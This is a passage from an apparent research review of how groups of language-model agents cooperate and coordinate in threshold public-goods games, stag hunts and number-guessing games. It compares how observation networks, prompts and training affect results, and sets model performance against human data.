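| Tokens each agent gives per round | Round in which the group reaches 800 | Rounds of reward left | Welfare if agents keep giving | Welfare if they stop at 800 |
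| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | never | 0 | 2566 | – |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 2053 | 2053 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 3723 | 4332 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 3648 | 5472 |

The group does best by giving everything at once and then stopping, but each agent gains more by leaving the giving to others. If nine agents give 10 tokens a round and the tenth gives nothing, the group reaches 800 in round 9 instead of round 8. The free rider saves 80 tokens and loses one payment of 40, while the group loses 400 in total.

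### What happened as agents saw more

After the first round, an operator decided whose past moves each agent could see. Each link let one agent see another's moves, but not the reverse, so ten agents had 90 possible links. Ilami and Heydari added links at random and ran 12 games at each of seven numbers of links, five of which appear here.

| Observation links | Average welfare |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3628 |
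| 25 | 3482 |
| 40 | 3057 |
| 70 | 3572 |
| 90 | 2793 |

Groups with no links earned about as much as if every agent had steadily given 10 or 20 tokens. Groups with all 90 links earned only 9% more than if nobody had ever contributed.

Ilami and Heydari think observation spreads free riding, because agents copy others who give little, but also helps the group coordinate the last contributions needed to reach the threshold. On this account, the free-riding effect is stronger at 40 links, the coordination effect is stronger at 55 to 70, and the free-riding effect is stronger again when everyone sees everything.

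The difference between no links and all links is well supported, even with only 12 games each. If you picked one game at random from each condition, the fully linked group would earn less about nine times in ten. The dip and recovery in between are much less certain, because results there varied far more from game to game. Ilami and Heydari treat the dip as a rough pattern.

Another of their results casts doubt on the recovery. They gave some groups the same total observation as 70 steady links, but concentrated it early or late in the game. These groups averaged 2728 and 2935, close to the result for all 90 links. Perhaps a steady flow of information sustains the push, as Ilami and Heydari suggest, but the 12 games with 70 steady links may also have gone unusually well by chance. Rerunning the games with 40 and 70 links would help settle this.

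### Copying and free riding

The agents copied one another. When the peers an agent could see had given 10 tokens more on average, its next contribution was about 5 tokens higher, compared with 1 token higher when the peers it couldn't see had given that much more.

Copying alone doesn't lower a group's contributions. If one agent gives 5 tokens, another gives 15, and each moves halfway toward the other, both then give 10 and the total stays at 20. Copying spreads free riding only if agents react more strongly to low contributions than to high ones, or if more agents see the low contributors than the high ones.

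Ilami and Heydari also ran a linear public goods game, which gives clearer evidence that observation reduced giving because welfare in that game depends only on how much agents contribute. Welfare fell from 9299 with no links to 5514 with all 90, which corresponds to a drop in contributions from about 13 tokens per agent per round to about 6.

Welfare in the threshold game is harder to interpret, because a group can also lose money by contributing after reaching 800. A group whose members each give 10 tokens throughout earns 3723, compared with 4332 if they stop once the group reaches 800. Agents that copy peers who are still giving could therefore lower welfare even if no one free rides.

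It is also unclear how much the links could help the group make the last contributions needed to reach the threshold, since every agent already knew the shortfall and the links added only information about who gave what. If 700 tokens are missing after one round and 600 after the next, an agent can work out that the group needs six more rounds at that pace.

Seeing individual contributions had the opposite effect in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Groups of ten agents, running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, played a linear game for ten rounds. In the baseline, where agents saw only the group's average, the share of their wealth they contributed fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Showing them each agent's contribution roughly cancelled this decline.

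One possible reason is that agents in this experiment could all see each other's contributions, so they could infer that others would notice a low one. In Ilami and Heydari's games, the links let an agent see what others had done, but not who could see its own moves. The models and the returns on contributions also differed, so the two experiments can't show whether being watched made the difference. They provide little evidence about publishing committed totals, as in the financial games, because agents there couldn't freely withdraw what they had committed.

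### Who sees whom

Ilami and Heydari then fixed the number of links at 40 and compared four ways to arrange them. The table gives average welfare over 12 games, with standard errors.

| Arrangement | Threshold game | Linear game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few agents with many links | 3567 ± 28 | 8870 ± 248 |
| A well-mixed network | 3425 ± 39 | 8032 ± 526 |
| The same number of links for every agent | 3135 ± 133 | 8761 ± 491 |
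| Two clusters joined by a bridge | 3110 ± 130 | 6189 ± 552 |

The two clusters did worst in both games, and also in a third game where agents earn more by going to a bar, but only if it isn't crowded. Ilami and Heydari favour the explanation that each cluster settles into its own bad habits and has too little contact with the rest of the group to correct them. The clusters' poor results reverse a familiar finding from evolutionary models, in which clusters protect cooperators because cooperators who mostly meet one another earn more and spread. The language models saw their peers' moves but not their earnings.

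The explanation fits the linear game better than the threshold game, where the two clusters barely differed from the network in which every agent had the same number of links. Groups with 40 random links averaged 3057, lower than any of the four arrangements. How links are arranged evidently matters in the threshold game, but the results don't show that clusters in particular are the problem.

### Ten copies in a stag hunt

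The same model did surprisingly well in a stag hunt that required all ten agents. Each agent got 20 if everyone hunted the stag, while a hare was always worth 12. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 60% chance that all nine others will do the same. If they decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to hunt the stag. With no messages and no links, groups averaged a welfare of 2082. Ten agents who always hunted hares would have earned 1540, and ten who always hunted the stag 2566, so the groups must have succeeded in roughly half the rounds or more.

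In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, mixed groups of four never cooperated without messages, although each agent there needed less confidence in the others. Groups made up of pairs from the same model families cooperated without messages about half the time, so copies of one model may coordinate more easily. Using Qwen isn't the whole explanation, because the mixed groups included a larger Qwen2.5 model.

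The prompts also encouraged different choices. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt called the hare the "safe, low-risk outcome" and told agents to consider the risk of coordination failure. The prompt for the ten copies stressed that everyone would earn far more by coordinating on the stag. It said that at least ten agents had to join but not that the group had exactly ten, so an agent may not have realised that one hare hunter would make the hunt fail. The ten copies also had 20 rounds to recover from a failure, while Madmoun and Lahlou's agents had three. Running the ten-agent prompt with mixed models would show how much the result depends on having identical agents.

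With only a little observation, most of it late in the game, even the ten copies averaged 1247, less than if they had all hunted hares. That result could be due to chance.

### Guessing numbers that add up

Observation was more useful in a game with no free riding. Ten agents each picked a number from 0 to 50, aiming for a total that matched a hidden target. The total missed the target by an average of about 67 with no observation links between agents, and by about 44 with all 90. The game isolates one part of the problem in a threshold game, the need for members to adjust to one another to reach a total. It is stricter, though, because going over the target counts as a failure.

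*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in a game of this kind. The human data came from *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation* (Roberts and Goldstone, 2011), in which 106 students played in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group had up to 15 rounds to hit a target between 51 and 100 exactly. Players couldn't talk or see one another's guesses. In half the games they learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learned by how much.

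Maini and colleagues gave models the same targets and group sizes. The table shows how often groups hit the target when they learned the exact error and their prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98% | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 100% | 72% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77% | 12% | 0% |
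| Llama 3.3 | 48% | 4% | 5% |

The two DeepSeek models did about as well as people in small and medium groups. Their lower rates in large groups could be due to chance, since each figure in that column comes from four groups playing five games each. Gemini and Llama did much worse than people as groups grew. All of these models are old by late 2026, so the table can't show how current models compare with people.

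Small groups that combined DeepSeek-V3, Gemini and Llama succeeded in only 14% of these games, less often than groups made up of any one of these models.

### Large swings

Learning the exact error made some models worse. Llama's small groups hit the target in 95% of games when they knew only the direction of the error, but in 48% when they also knew its size. People needed fewer rounds when they knew the size, but reports differ on how many fewer. For small groups of people who knew only the direction, Maini and colleagues report an average of 9.3 rounds, while Roberts and Goldstone report 6.8 for the same groups. Both report an average of about 4.3 rounds when people knew the exact error.

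Seeing the exact error probably leads each agent to try to correct all of it. If three players' total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the total ends up 60 too high. Maini and colleagues measured how much groups changed their total for each unit of error, where 1 is a perfect correction. People averaged 0.77 and the models 1.39.

A correction of 0.77 reduces an error of 30 to about 7, and then to less than 2. Even a correction of 1.39 would bring a group to the target fairly quickly if the group overshot by the same proportion every time. But Llama's groups corrected by about 1.86. At that rate, a group that is 30 too low goes to 26 too high, then 22 too low, then 19 too high, so it approaches the target very slowly.

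Identical agents can also get stuck just short of the target. Two copies that always pick the same number can only produce even totals, so they can't total 75 unless one changes its number while the other keeps its own. This may be why DeepSeek-V3, when it answered without step-by-step reasoning, failed in 30% of the small-group games but missed by only about 1 on average when it failed.

### Letting someone else adjust

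People in large groups found a way to do this without talking. Roberts and Goldstone found that fewer players changed their numbers as the group approached the target. In large groups, some players kept reacting to the feedback while others stopped, and groups finished sooner when their members differed more in how much they reacted. Many players said afterwards that they had stopped near the end because they expected someone else to make the last correction. Doing nothing often helped the group here, though in a threshold game it may be free riding.

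The models kept changing their numbers. In games where players learned the exact error, 19% of people in large groups kept the same number throughout, but Maini and colleagues found no model that did. People also got faster over successive games, whereas most models showed little improvement. These differences applied even to models whose groups succeeded about as often as groups of people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a repeated dilemma on a network, where groups of models matched people's overall cooperation but individual agents responded to their neighbours differently.

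Telling agents to take on roles hasn't clearly solved the problem. When Maini and colleagues used a prompt that advised each agent to develop a consistent role and react less if others were overreacting, most models needed more rounds. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave ten copies of GPT-4.1 different personas and told them to think about what the others might do. The agents developed more stable differences, but groups didn't succeed significantly more often. With a basic prompt, each extra member lowered a group's odds of success by about 8%.

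Training changed the behaviour more directly. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. During training, it went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Groups often solved the most games with versions from the middle of training, which kept their numbers only some of the time. A group tends to overshoot when every agent changes its number, and it can't correct its error when none does.
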